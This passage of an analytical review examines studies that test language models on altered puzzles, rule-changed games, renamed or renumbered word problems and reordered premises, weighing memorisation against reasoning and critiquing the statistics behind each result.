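People were less accurate when a puzzle had an extra twist, such as a string in reverse order. Their accuracy fell to 35.8%, not far above GPT-4's 27.1%, and an alphabet of symbols now hurt them as well. The finding that people adapt better than models therefore holds mainly for the easiest puzzles.

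Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to an earlier version of this work. They argued that a rearranged alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, which requires counting, a known weakness of language models. A model might therefore get the answer wrong even if it could reason by analogy. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up the letters' positions. It then did about as well as people. The result held for a second, newly made alphabet, so prior exposure to the puzzles did not explain it.

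The error tables in the reply imply that GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles. It got 64 of 80 right on four types of puzzle, such as extending a sequence or moving to the next letter, but only 6 of 40 on the other two types, which involve repairing or sorting a sequence.

Many of those errors were defensible. In one example, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", which puts the letters in the order of the new alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth letters. A solver who applies the same swap to the next string follows a valid rule but gets no credit. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors fitted a valid alternative rule. A wrong answer on this test is therefore weaker evidence of failed reasoning than a wrong answer in arithmetic.

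Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that solving most of these puzzles requires knowing only which letter comes before or after another, not that "b" is the sixth letter. Their comprehension checks support this view. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time.

Trouble with counting is a better explanation for failures when letters move by two places. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten sequence-extension puzzles with such steps, even with code available. It used the code to measure the step only in the one it solved.

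The code experiment by Webb and colleagues also changed two things at once. The version of GPT-4 with code could count more reliably, and it could write out its reasoning at length, while the ordinary version was told to give only its answer. Either difference could have produced the improvement. A fairer comparison would have let both versions reason in writing and given code to only one.

Counting errors can't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the empty cell, normally at the bottom right. GPT-4 solved 81% of these, but only 48% when the empty cell could be anywhere, while people's score rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4 or people. In a separate check on one simple grid, GPT-4 located the empty cell in all nine positions. It had apparently learned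 to continue a pattern from its end, which worked poorly when the gap came earlier. As with the letter puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell's prompts called for an immediate answer, so these results provide little evidence about models that reason in writing first.

### When the usual method stops working

Addition in base 9 still uses the ordinary column method, but in the hard versions in MATH-Perturb, the benchmark with the round-table seating problem, the original method no longer works. Huang and colleagues had twelve doctoral students write the altered problems, and a second person checked each answer. The students often raised the degree of a polynomial, removed a convenient symmetry or made a number too large to try every case. The models were allowed to write out their reasoning but not to run code, because a short search program would have solved many of the problems.

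| Model | 279 originals | 279 simple changes | 279 hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues highlight drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini between the simple and hard versions. The drops from the original problems to the hard versions are 15.78 and 14.33 points, respectively. The simple changes barely lowered the scores of the three strongest models, so these models had not just memorized the answers to these problems.

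MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, shows heavier memorisation. The MATH collection has a training part, which developers are free to train on, and a test part. MetaMath solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but only 7% of their simple variants. On the test part, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the variants. Evidently, what it had learned from the training problems did not carry over even to versions with different numbers.

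Nothing similar appears for o1-mini, which lost about 15 points on hard versions of training problems and 17 on hard versions of test problems. But this comparison cannot rule out memorisation, because test problems also leak into training data, as Qwen's word-for-word completions of MATH-500 showed.

It is harder to tell how much of a 16-point gap comes from misapplied methods and how much from the extra difficulty. The 20 o1-mini errors that Huang and colleagues read allow a rough estimate. They drew these errors from the hard problems that o1-mini had failed after solving an easier version, of which there were between 56 and 60. If memorised methods caused 40% of these failures, they account for 22 to 24 problems, or 8 to 9 points, which is about half of the gap. With only 20 errors read, the true share could easily be between 20% and 60%, or 4 to 13 points.

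The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was lower, at 25% of errors. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models make fewer ordinary mistakes, so misapplied methods account for a larger share of their remaining errors. A stronger model can therefore have a larger share of these errors while making fewer of them overall.

In another test, models saw the original problem and its solution before the hard version. This sometimes made their performance worse, because they missed the small difference in wording and copied the solution they had just read. In these cases the misleading method came from the prompt, so a model can follow an old method too readily even when it isn't relying on memory of its training data.

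### A shootout in which misses score

Difficulty is much less of a concern when the task only requires counting to five. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave models the commentary of a soccer shootout. Each team takes five shots, each equally likely to hit or miss, and the model has to say which team won or whether both did. Each prompt states the rules in full and asks the model to show its reasoning. The researchers tested each of 14 models on 100 games under each of seven sets of rules.

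| Rules | 12 non-reasoning models, average | Gemma-2-27B | 2 reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shootout | 96% | 81% | 100% |
| Misses score instead of hits | 89% | 48% | 100% |
| Lowest score wins | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Teams earn ice cream instead of points | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| Teams earn cars instead of points | 96% | 85% | 100% |
| Teams shoot a net at a ball | 95% | 82% | 100% |
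| Teams shoot a net at a ball, and misses score | 89% | 55% | 100% |

The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, made no mistakes in 1,400 games. Both date from 2025, so the test was already too easy to test the best models when it appeared. Several other models also had perfect or nearly perfect scores. The average fell under the misses rule mainly because of a few weak models.

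Gemma-2-27B, an open model that Google released in 2024, had by far the largest drop. Its score makes it possible to estimate how often it ignored the rule. Each team takes five shots, so the team with more hits has fewer misses and loses when misses count. A model that ignores the rule and counts hits therefore names the wrong winner in every game except a tie, which is a tie under either rule.

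There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten hits and misses. A tie requires both teams to have the same number of hits, and the number of ways for this to happen is

1² + 5² + 10² + 10² + 5² + 1² = 252.

A model that always ignored the rule but made no other mistakes would therefore be right in 24.6% of games (252/1,024). Gemma scored 48%, well above that, so it must have followed the rule at least some of the time.

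If Gemma ignored the rule in a share *m* of games and otherwise answered perfectly, its accuracy would be (1 − *m*) + 0.246*m*, which equals 48% when *m* is 69%. But Gemma got only 81% even on ordinary soccer. If it made the same 19% of other mistakes here, spread evenly over all games, and those mistakes never produced a right answer by luck, its accuracy would be 0.81 × (1 − 0.754*m*), and *m* would be 54%. If all its ordinary mistakes were on ties, *m* would be only 44%. Gemma probably ignored the rule in about half of the games, assuming that counting misses is no harder for it than counting hits. Checking its wrong answers would test that assumption, since a model that ignores the rule should consistently name the team with more hits.

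Gemma could follow the "lowest score wins" rule. It scored 78%, close to its result on the ordinary game, whereas a model that ignored the rule would also be right only on ties. One difference is that a model applies this rule once, at the end, but has to apply the misses rule to each of ten shots. Perhaps Gemma returned to the usual scoring partway through the shots. The rewards of ice cream and cars did not lower accuracy, so strange content alone was not the problem.

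Albright and colleagues also report that models did worse when given examples. When the prompt began with three solved games under the same rules, average accuracy over all models and rules fell from 94.6% to 81.8%. The comparison is not quite fair because, according to their description of the method, they took the examples and the test question from the half of the earlier games that had been hardest for the models, while the score without examples covers all the games.

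This selection makes the effect look larger than it was, but it can't explain all of it. Even if the harder half of the games contained every error, choosing that half would only double the error rate, from 5.4% to 10.8%. With examples, the rate was 18.2%. DeepSeek-R1, which had made no errors in 700 games, made 55 in 700 with examples. Something about the examples or their question-and-answer format probably hurt performance. In base 9, by contrast, 16 worked examples greatly helped GPT-4, so neither study supports a general claim about examples.

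With the examples, Gemma's accuracy under the misses rule dropped to 7%. Guessing at random among three possible answers would give 33%, so Gemma was making a consistent mistake. Ignoring the rule would produce a score this low if Gemma also got most ties wrong.

### Finding a rule that nobody has stated

In the shootout, the prompt includes the new rule and the model only has to apply it. In the letter puzzles, the prompt includes the alphabet, but the solver has to infer the change from an example. A model could be good at applying a stated rule but bad at inferring one, or the reverse.

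In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well much more recent models find unstated rules. They took 20 classic scientific laws and 24 relations from papers published between April 30 and September 15, 2026. For each, they built one simulated system that obeys the real law and another that obeys an altered version, for example with a different exponent or an extra term. The model must submit a formula that predicts the system's behaviour for new inputs.

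In the "discovery" version, the model gets a description of the system but no candidate formulas. In the "identification" version, it gets the real and altered formulas combined into one, with a hidden switch that selects between them. The model no longer has to invent the altered law, but it still has to work out which formula applies, so the task differs from following a stated rule.

The strongest model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The table shows how often its formula was accurate on all the hidden test inputs. The figure in brackets is the share of attempts where the formula also matched the true one exactly.

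| GPT-6 Astra | Classic law | Altered classic law | Law from 2026 | Altered law from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, no observations | 98% (78%) | 0% (0%) | 25% (8%) | 8% (0%) |
| Identification, four observations | 100% (82%) | 100% (88%) | 78% (39%) | 72% (38%) |
| Identification, own experiments | 100% (80%) | 100% (85%) | 97% (49%) | 96% (44%) |
| Discovery, no observations | 57% (37%) | 0% (0%) | 24% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
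| Discovery, four observations | 100% (67%) | 20% (0%) | 90% (21%) | 42% (10%) |
| Discovery, own experiments | 100% (63%) | 95% (2%) | 100% (19%) | 99% (17%) |

Without observations, GPT-6 Astra always chose wrongly when the classic law was altered. This was not a reasoning failure, because nothing in the task indicated that the familiar law was false. Given four observations, it chose the altered law every time. GPT-6 Astra therefore abandoned the familiar law when it was shown the alternative and the evidence favoured that alternative.

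Discovering laws from four observations was much harder, with a success rate of 20% on altered classic laws and 100% on the real ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to familiar knowledge interfering. But many formulas can fit four observations, and knowing the real law helps a model pick the right one. The gap may therefore come more from that knowledge helping with the real laws than from it hurting with the altered ones.

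The laws from 2026 help to separate these explanations because their source papers appeared after GPT-6 Astra's stated training cutoff, so the model could hardly have memorised them. Its success rate with four observations still fell from 90% on the real laws to 42% on the altered ones. This suggests that the altered laws are also less natural or more complicated than the real ones. General knowledge of physics may help the model with real laws too, even new ones, since it got 24% of them right from the description alone.

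When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments, nearly all of the gap disappeared. It found accurate formulas for 95% of altered classic laws and 99% of altered new ones. But it often needed many experiments and did not search efficiently. It found accurate formulas for 31% of altered new laws within eight experiments, compared with 65% when the researchers chose eight observations for it.

Exact formulas were much rarer, at 2% for altered classic laws. Strict scoring may partly explain the low rate. In identification, GPT-6 Astra was shown the right formula and predicted perfectly, yet its answer matched exactly in only 80% to 88% of attempts on classic laws with observations. But strict scoring probably doesn't fully explain the much lower figures for discovery. Zhao and colleagues report that strong models tended to fit the data with polynomials instead of looking for a physically meaningful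 relation. A polynomial can match another kind of formula very closely over the range of inputs tested and still be wrong outside it.

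## Experiments that swap names and change numbers

Changing the names or numbers in a problem, unlike changing its rules, doesn't change the method needed to solve it. A model that reads the problem and applies the method should therefore do about as well as before. If it does worse, the likely reason depends on whether the names or the numbers were changed.

### What each edit takes away

Suppose a passage gives the population of Paris as 2.1 million and Lyon as 0.5 million, and the question asks for twice the population of Paris. The answer is 4.2 million. The table starts with a story problem about a person nobody has heard of, then shows edits to this passage.

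| Edit | Example | Correct answer | Contradicts what the model knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name for the same role | Ella, who has 4 pens and buys 3, becomes Nora | 7, as before | No |
| Two known entities exchanged | Paris has 0.5 million people, Lyon 2.1 million | 1 million | Yes |
| Invented entities | Velmora has 2.1 million people, Tarsk 0.5 million | 4.2 million, as before | No |
| Abstract labels | City A has 2.1 million people, City B 0.5 million | 4.2 million, as before | No |
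| New numbers | Paris has 3 million people, Lyon 0.9 million | 6 million | Yes |

Changing a number in a problem creates a knowledge conflict only when the model has learned the original number. The number of pens Ella has in a word problem is invented, so changing it doesn't contradict any known fact.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied these contradictions in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In one example, the edited passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and the system still answers "Germany". The passage no longer supports that answer, so it must come from training. But a careful reader might also suspect a misprint and answer "Germany". A test with a knowledge conflict therefore partly measures whether a model relies on the text it is given.

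Invented names avoid that problem, but they also remove any help the model got from familiar names. Abstract labels do the same and are easier to mix up, which may be why Gemini did so much worse when basketball players were numbered than when they had invented names.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known experiment that both swaps names and changes numbers is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, giving 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested about two dozen models, all now outdated.

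Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. The strongest models' scores hardly changed, with GPT-4o losing less than a point on average. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, with a gap between the best and worst sets of about 12 points for Gemma2-9B and 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, two small open models. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the scores of a model that really reasons should not vary like this, and suggested that the models were matching patterns from training.

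However, chance alone would produce most of this spread. If a solver has an 80% chance of getting each problem right, its scores on sets of 100 problems have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. With 50 sets, the best typically beats the worst by about 18 points. The expected spread is somewhat smaller if some templates are much easier than others, but a spread of 12 to 15 points is still normal. A pupil who makes occasional slips would show the same pattern, so the spread shows only that these models made mistakes, which was already clear from their average scores.

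The average drops are also uncertain. A score of 80 on the 100 original problems has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the ranges for the old and new problems overlap unless the drop is large. The fact that most models scored lower on the new problems is better evidence, but they were all tested on the same 100 originals, so any quirk in that selection would have affected all of them.

The new versions could also have larger numbers. In one original problem, Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings her total to 62 toys, so the answer is 14 balls. The template for this problem allows only answers of 85 or more, so it cannot produce the original. Small models make more mistakes with larger sums even if they have memorised nothing, so larger numbers could also explain why changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

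If arithmetic mistakes caused the drop, it should shrink when a model writes a program and a computer does the calculations. Kutakh (2026) tested this in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs from GSM-Symbolic.

| Method | Original | Altered | Right only on the original | Right only on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
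| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Code written and run step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Writing code did not help, so arithmetic errors probably don't explain the small drop that remains. Kutakh suggests that code may even make a model less robust, because a computer will run a program even if it misstates the problem. But the differences between the methods were not statistically significant, and a single problem accounts for much of them.

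The 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, so each original appears about ten times. In one problem, Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". That could mean 20 corns, if the number of cannoli is the 60 he bought, or 60 corns, if it is the 100 he now has. Both code methods failed on 9 of the 11 altered versions of this problem, and prose failed on 2. Without this problem, prose and step-by-step code would each have about 16 problems that they solved only in the original version.

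Another problem has a flawed answer key. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, and her plants are one foot wide with gaps of 1.5 feet between them. She already owns 17 plants, and each additional one costs $6. The key gives $342 as the cost of filling the bed, which is right only if the plants have no width. The bed holds exactly 45 plants and 44 gaps, so Pat needs 28 more plants, which cost $168. All three methods consistently gave about $162, one plant short. Kutakh counts this as a misunderstanding by the model but acknowledges that the problem itself might be at fault. When a flawed problem is made into a template, every version has the same flaw.

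We would also expect a small drop if Claude Haiku 4.5 had trained on the altered problems. Kutakh points out that GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training data ended.

### Names that a model recognises

A name can affect a model's answer by making a famous problem recognisable. Bowen Jiang and colleagues tested for this in *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), where "token bias" means that a model's answer depends on a word irrelevant to the logic. One puzzle asks how many races it takes to find the three fastest of 25 horses if only five can run at a time. The answer is still seven if the horses become bunnies, but GPT-4 and Claude models did significantly worse when the researchers changed the animals and the numbers, perhaps because the new wording no longer triggered the familiar solution.

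Replacing the words for relations may hurt performance more than replacing names. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), Xiaojuan Tang and colleagues gave models facts and rules about families. Replacing people's names with labels such as "e1" lowered performance somewhat, but replacing relations such as "parent" with symbols lowered it more. The word "parent" lets a model use what it has learned about families to fill in or check a step, which a name like "Alice" does not.

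Strange names might make a text harder for anyone to follow, so Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, tested people as well as models. They used six kinds of task about television shows, films and novels, such as working out who is speaking in a scene. They replaced characters' names with placeholders, names from the same culture or names from another culture. For example, Sheldon and Amy became P0 and P1, Andrew and Sally, or Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

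In a separate test, the researchers asked the models which work an excerpt came from. The models did worst when the new names came from another culture. On the six tasks, new names reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3 by up to 45%.

People's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, and nobody considered any item unsolvable. In 300 further judgments, nobody found that the new names had changed the correct answer or made it ambiguous. Name changes therefore do not necessarily make a task harder for people, and reading difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' large drops in accuracy.

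However, those losses do not prove that the models had been reciting scripts. New names also prevent a model from using what it knows about the characters, which is a reasonable way to guess who is speaking in a familiar show. Jiang and Ferraro tried to compensate by adding short descriptions of the characters to the speaker-guessing task. When they instead kept the real names and told the models to rely on relationships, events and personalities rather than remembered lines, accuracy fell by only about 10%.

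### Real passages and invented copies

MemoReason, which Tighidet and colleagues published in September 2026, is a more controlled test. It has 100 texts, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as space missions, companies and natural disasters. Each text has twelve questions. Three ask for a fact stated in the text, three require arithmetic, three require reasoning about dates or durations, and three require some other inference. Each group of three has one question whose answer changes when the names and numbers change, one whose answer stays the same, and one that cannot be answered from the text.

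The researchers made ten invented versions of each text, which gave them 12,000 altered questions to compare with the 1,200 originals. An AI model drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

Much of the work went into keeping the invented texts coherent. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order. The new numbers come from limited ranges around the old ones, to avoid impossible values such as a person living to 800. This also makes the test less open to the objection, made about GSM-Symbolic, that the new numbers were larger. The researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure that the invented names did not exist. They also toned down phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which would have pointed to a real person and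 created a knowledge conflict.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the real to the invented versions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The first four columns of figures cover questions whose answers change, and the last covers reasoning questions whose answers stay the same.

| Model | Arithmetic | Dates | Other inference | All reasoning | All reasoning, same answer |
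|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.2* | −6.7* | −9.6* | −7.8* | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −4.7* | −7.4* | −11.8* | −8.0* | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.3* | −4.4* | −10.0* | −6.6* | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −4.8* | −4.8* | −11.3* | −7.0* | −3.3* |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.5* | −2.6 | −10.4* | −6.5* | −4.2* |
| Gemma-4-26B | −6.9* | −4.6 | −8.1* | −6.5* | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −4.1 | −12.6* | −6.6* | +1.5 |
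| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −1.4 | −15.6* | −7.4 | −8.1* | −3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −4.0 | −3.7 | −15.7* | −7.8* | −6.0* |

All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed, and six did significantly worse on the arithmetic alone. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 325 of the 3,000 altered reasoning questions wrong, or about 11%, compared with about 3% of the originals.

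Part of the loss may have little to do with reasoning. On questions that only ask for a fact stated in the text, all nine models also scored 2 to 9 points lower when the answer changed. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7 points on both these questions and the reasoning questions. A model that has trouble finding or reproducing an unfamiliar name will also get some reasoning questions wrong.

The models' losses on reasoning questions are also similar, at 6.5 to 8.1 points, although their error rates on the invented versions range from 11% to 54%. Familiarity might help all models about equally, but the losses would also be similar if a small share of the invented questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, since every model would then lose the same few points. The team's checks make widespread errors unlikely. One audit found problems in about 1.4% of the questions, which the team corrected before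 release. A test with people, like the one by Jiang and Ferraro, would show whether the invented versions are harder in themselves.

The small losses in the last column fit less well with unfamiliarity as the cause, but they come from different questions. If an answer stays the same when every name and number is replaced, it cannot depend much on them, so an unfamiliar name is less likely to cause a mistake.

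More training in step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes a chain of thought, scored 15.0 points higher than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on the original reasoning questions and 12.6 points higher on the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B's gap over all questions was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at both medium and high effort, but these differences were not significant.

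If familiarity comes from repeated exposure, replacing names should reduce performance most on texts whose names are common in the training data. Tighidet and colleagues tested this for OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data are public, by counting how often each text's names occur there. They found no clear relationship between these counts and the drop in performance. This prediction of the familiarity explanation therefore failed, although the count is a crude measure because a name can be common without the model having learned the facts in question.

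### Why so few wrong answers repeat the old one

Recalled answers can account for few of the mistakes on the altered reasoning questions, since the shortcut rates given earlier were only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers. Claude repeated the original answer in about 7 of its 325 mistakes, while the change to invented texts added about 230 mistakes. Even if all 7 came from memory, they would explain only about 3% of the increase. The highest such share for any of the nine models is about a sixth, and some of the matches must be coincidences, especially where the answers are small numbers.

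This argument has a gap because the invented names might have prevented recall. A model could have recalled answers on the original texts, failed to recognise the versions with invented names, and made ordinary mistakes on them. Its shortcut rate would be low even though memory had raised its original score.

Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran a version that kept the real names but changed the numbers and dates. If real names trigger recall, the models should often give the old answers. The shortcut rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2% for the four models they tested, including Claude. This is stronger evidence against answer recall than the main experiment.

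The shortcut rate, which counts how often a model gives the original answer, can miss subtler uses of memory. Suppose a question asks how long a space programme lasted. The real programme ran from 1961 to 1972, which is 11 years, but the altered text says 1958 to 1975, which is 17. A model might read 1975 correctly but use the remembered start date, 1961, and answer 14. Memory caused this mistake, but it is not counted in the shortcut rate because 14 is not the original answer. A tester could look for such mistakes by calculating the answer that each remembered number would produce and counting how often the model gives it.

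Memory of the real programme could also help a model even if it supplies none of the numbers, because the model may find the relevant sentences more easily or detect when a step has gone wrong.

The researchers also compared the effects of changing names and changing numbers on 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. New numbers beside real names conflict with facts from the model's training, while invented names mostly make the question less familiar.

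| Change in accuracy, in points | New numbers and dates only | New names only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −0.6 | −3.8* | −4.6* |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −0.8 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −4.5* | −1.7 | −4.0* |

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct seems to have done worse without the familiar names, while Qwen had more trouble with the new numbers. Qwen did almost as badly when the names changed too, which left little conflict with remembered facts, so such conflict may not explain its result. These patterns are tentative because they come from only three models, with margins of error of 2 to 4 points.

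A further test replaced only some of the names and numbers in each text. If knowledge conflict does extra harm, a mixture of real and invented facts should be harder than a fully invented text. Accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the entities were new, then rose slightly in six of the seven models tested. Claude went from 95.7% on the real texts to 91.9% with 80% replaced and 92.3% with everything replaced. The rise was always less than one percentage point, and Tighidet and colleagues note that these results do not show it to be statistically significant. Conflict may therefore do a little harm, but most of the loss in accuracy remains when everything is replaced.

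### New numbers in old problems

Changing the numbers in a story problem seldom contradicts what a model has learned, so it is a simpler test of whether the model has memorized the answer. Barker and colleagues automated such changes in June 2026. For each problem, a language model writes a formula for the solution, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer. The model then proposes new numbers and lists the words to edit, and the program makes the edits and computes the new answer.

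In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. The altered version has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", so the answer is 30 + 30/5 = 36. The check on the formula can't catch every error. For example, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both give 4, but only one will still be right when the numbers change.

Barker and colleagues altered only the 1,885 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS-120B had solved, and 732 remained after strict checks. They measured each model's drop from 100%, although the other two models had not solved all the originals. The models' scores on the original benchmark allow a fairer estimate. GPT-OSS failed only 115 of the 2,000 original problems, so at least 1,512 of the 1,627 that Gemma4-31B solved must be among the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. Gemma therefore solved between 80% and 86% of those 1,885.

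| Model | Altered GSM8K problems | Reported drop | Drop from the model's own estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 74.2% | 25.8 points | 6 to 12 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 80.6% | 19.4 points | 1 to 7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.8% | 12.2 points | 12.2 points |

The estimates assume that the 732 problems were typical of those GPT-OSS had solved. If they were easier than average, the real drops were larger. The selection causes a different problem for GPT-OSS, because the team chose problems it had answered correctly once, and it might have missed some of them on a second attempt even if they were unchanged. Rerunning it on the original problems would show how many.

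The other two benchmarks in the study, MAWPS and MultiArith, have shorter and more regular problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 88.4% of the original MAWPS problems and 96.6% of the altered ones, but because of the selection, this counts as a drop of 3.4 points. New numbers evidently did little harm on these problems.

Recall should be easier to detect when a model cannot work out the answer in writing. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, using 250 GSM8K problems in eleven languages and three small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They supplied an empty chain of thought so that each model had to answer at once. They kept the problems that a model solved at least once in ten such attempts, then changed one number in each, usually by 1 or 2. They also had the problems reworded without changing the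 answer.

| English problems | Old answer after a new number, no working | Old answer after a new number, with working | Reworded problem solved, no working | Reworded problem solved, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14B model | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32B model | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

These rates of old answers and the much lower 1% to 3% in MemoReason measure different things. Liu and colleagues count a problem if the old answer appears in any of ten attempts, while the MemoReason figure is a share of single wrong answers. About 10% of the edits also left the correct answer unchanged, and because the edits are so small, a model that guesses near the right value may hit the old answer by chance. Liu and colleagues' rates are therefore upper limits on recall.

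The decline when the models could write out their working is more informative, because both conditions used the same edits and the same ten attempts. It suggests that the models sometimes gave a stored or guessed answer when they had to reply at once, and did so less often when they could calculate. The results for reworded problems suggest that this did not depend on the exact wording. Some of the failures on the reworded problems would probably also occur if the unchanged problems were rerun, since a problem qualified with just one success in ten attempts.

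Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoLaux*, changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems from recent Chinese high school entrance exams and had people check each one. They report no significant change in performance. On problems with up to four steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B scored the same as before, o3 did 0.7 points better and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 4.3 points worse. The five models tested gave the original problem's answer to the altered version in 0% to 2.5% of cases, at most about four problems.

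The sample is too small to rule out a drop of a few points. The test is also weak evidence about whether models rely on remembered methods, because the original solution still works with the new numbers. In one pair, changing a length from 5 to 10 doubles the whole figure, so the answer changes from 3 + √2 to 6 + 2√2.

The models may never have seen these problems. Fu and colleagues checked whether models could reproduce the benchmark's text and found almost no overlap. The accuracy result is therefore most useful as a control. It shows that changing the numbers need not lower accuracy when the method and difficulty stay the same, but not how the same models would do on altered versions of problems that have circulated online for years.

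## Experiments that scramble the order

A tester can also reorder a problem's sentences without changing its names, numbers or rules. If the correct answer stays the same, the model has lost no information, so a drop in accuracy must come from how it handles the text.

### When order matters

Suppose Sam has $100, spends half his money and then spends another $10. He has $40 left. If he spends the $10 first, he has $45 left, so swapping the two purchases changes the problem. Moving a sentence can also change what "then", "the rest" or "she" refers to. Facts that don't depend on each other can come in any order, like the baskets in the shuffled basketball games.

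Even then, order can affect a language model, because it reads from left to right and can use only earlier text as it processes each word. Take this problem:

> Mia has 4 red beads. She has twice as many blue beads as red ones. She has 3 more green beads than blue ones. How many green beads does she have?

The model can work out a number after each statement: 4 red, 8 blue, 11 green. Now reverse the statements:

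> Mia has 3 more green beads than blue ones. She has twice as many blue beads as red ones. She has 4 red beads. How many green beads does she have?

The answer is still 11, but the model can't calculate anything until the third sentence, and then it needs the second sentence followed by the first. If it has to answer at once, it must do both steps before writing anything. With a chain of thought, it can write "4 red, so 8 blue, so 11 green". This puts the facts in a useful order, and each step can draw on the ones already written. The model still has to pick the right sentence each time. A model that used the numbers in the order given might double 3 to get 6, then add 4 and answer 10.

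### Logic rules out of sequence

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested four models that are long out of date. Its logic problems listed facts such as "Alice is ag" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". Because the words were made up, the models had little to recall. They had to prove a conclusion about Alice and name the fact or rule behind each step, and only a completely valid proof counted as correct.

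The team generated 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules and put the rules of each problem in five different orders. They measured the scrambling with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all rule pairs that are in the same order as in the proof minus the share in the opposite order. Tau is 1 when the rules follow the proof, 0 when half of the pairs are in each order and −1 when the rules run exactly backwards.

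| Valid proofs, 12 rules | Proof order (tau = 1) | tau = 0.5 | tau = 0 | tau = −0.5 | Reverse order (tau = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them, and the two weakest almost never succeeded with any other order. On problems with only four rules, GPT-4-turbo got about 99% right in every order, so scrambling hurt it only on longer proofs.

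PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order of the rules moved further from their order in the proof. GPT-4-turbo scored lowest with the mildest scrambling and did better when the rules were reversed. Chen and colleagues point out that a reversed list suits a proof that starts from the conclusion and works back to the facts.

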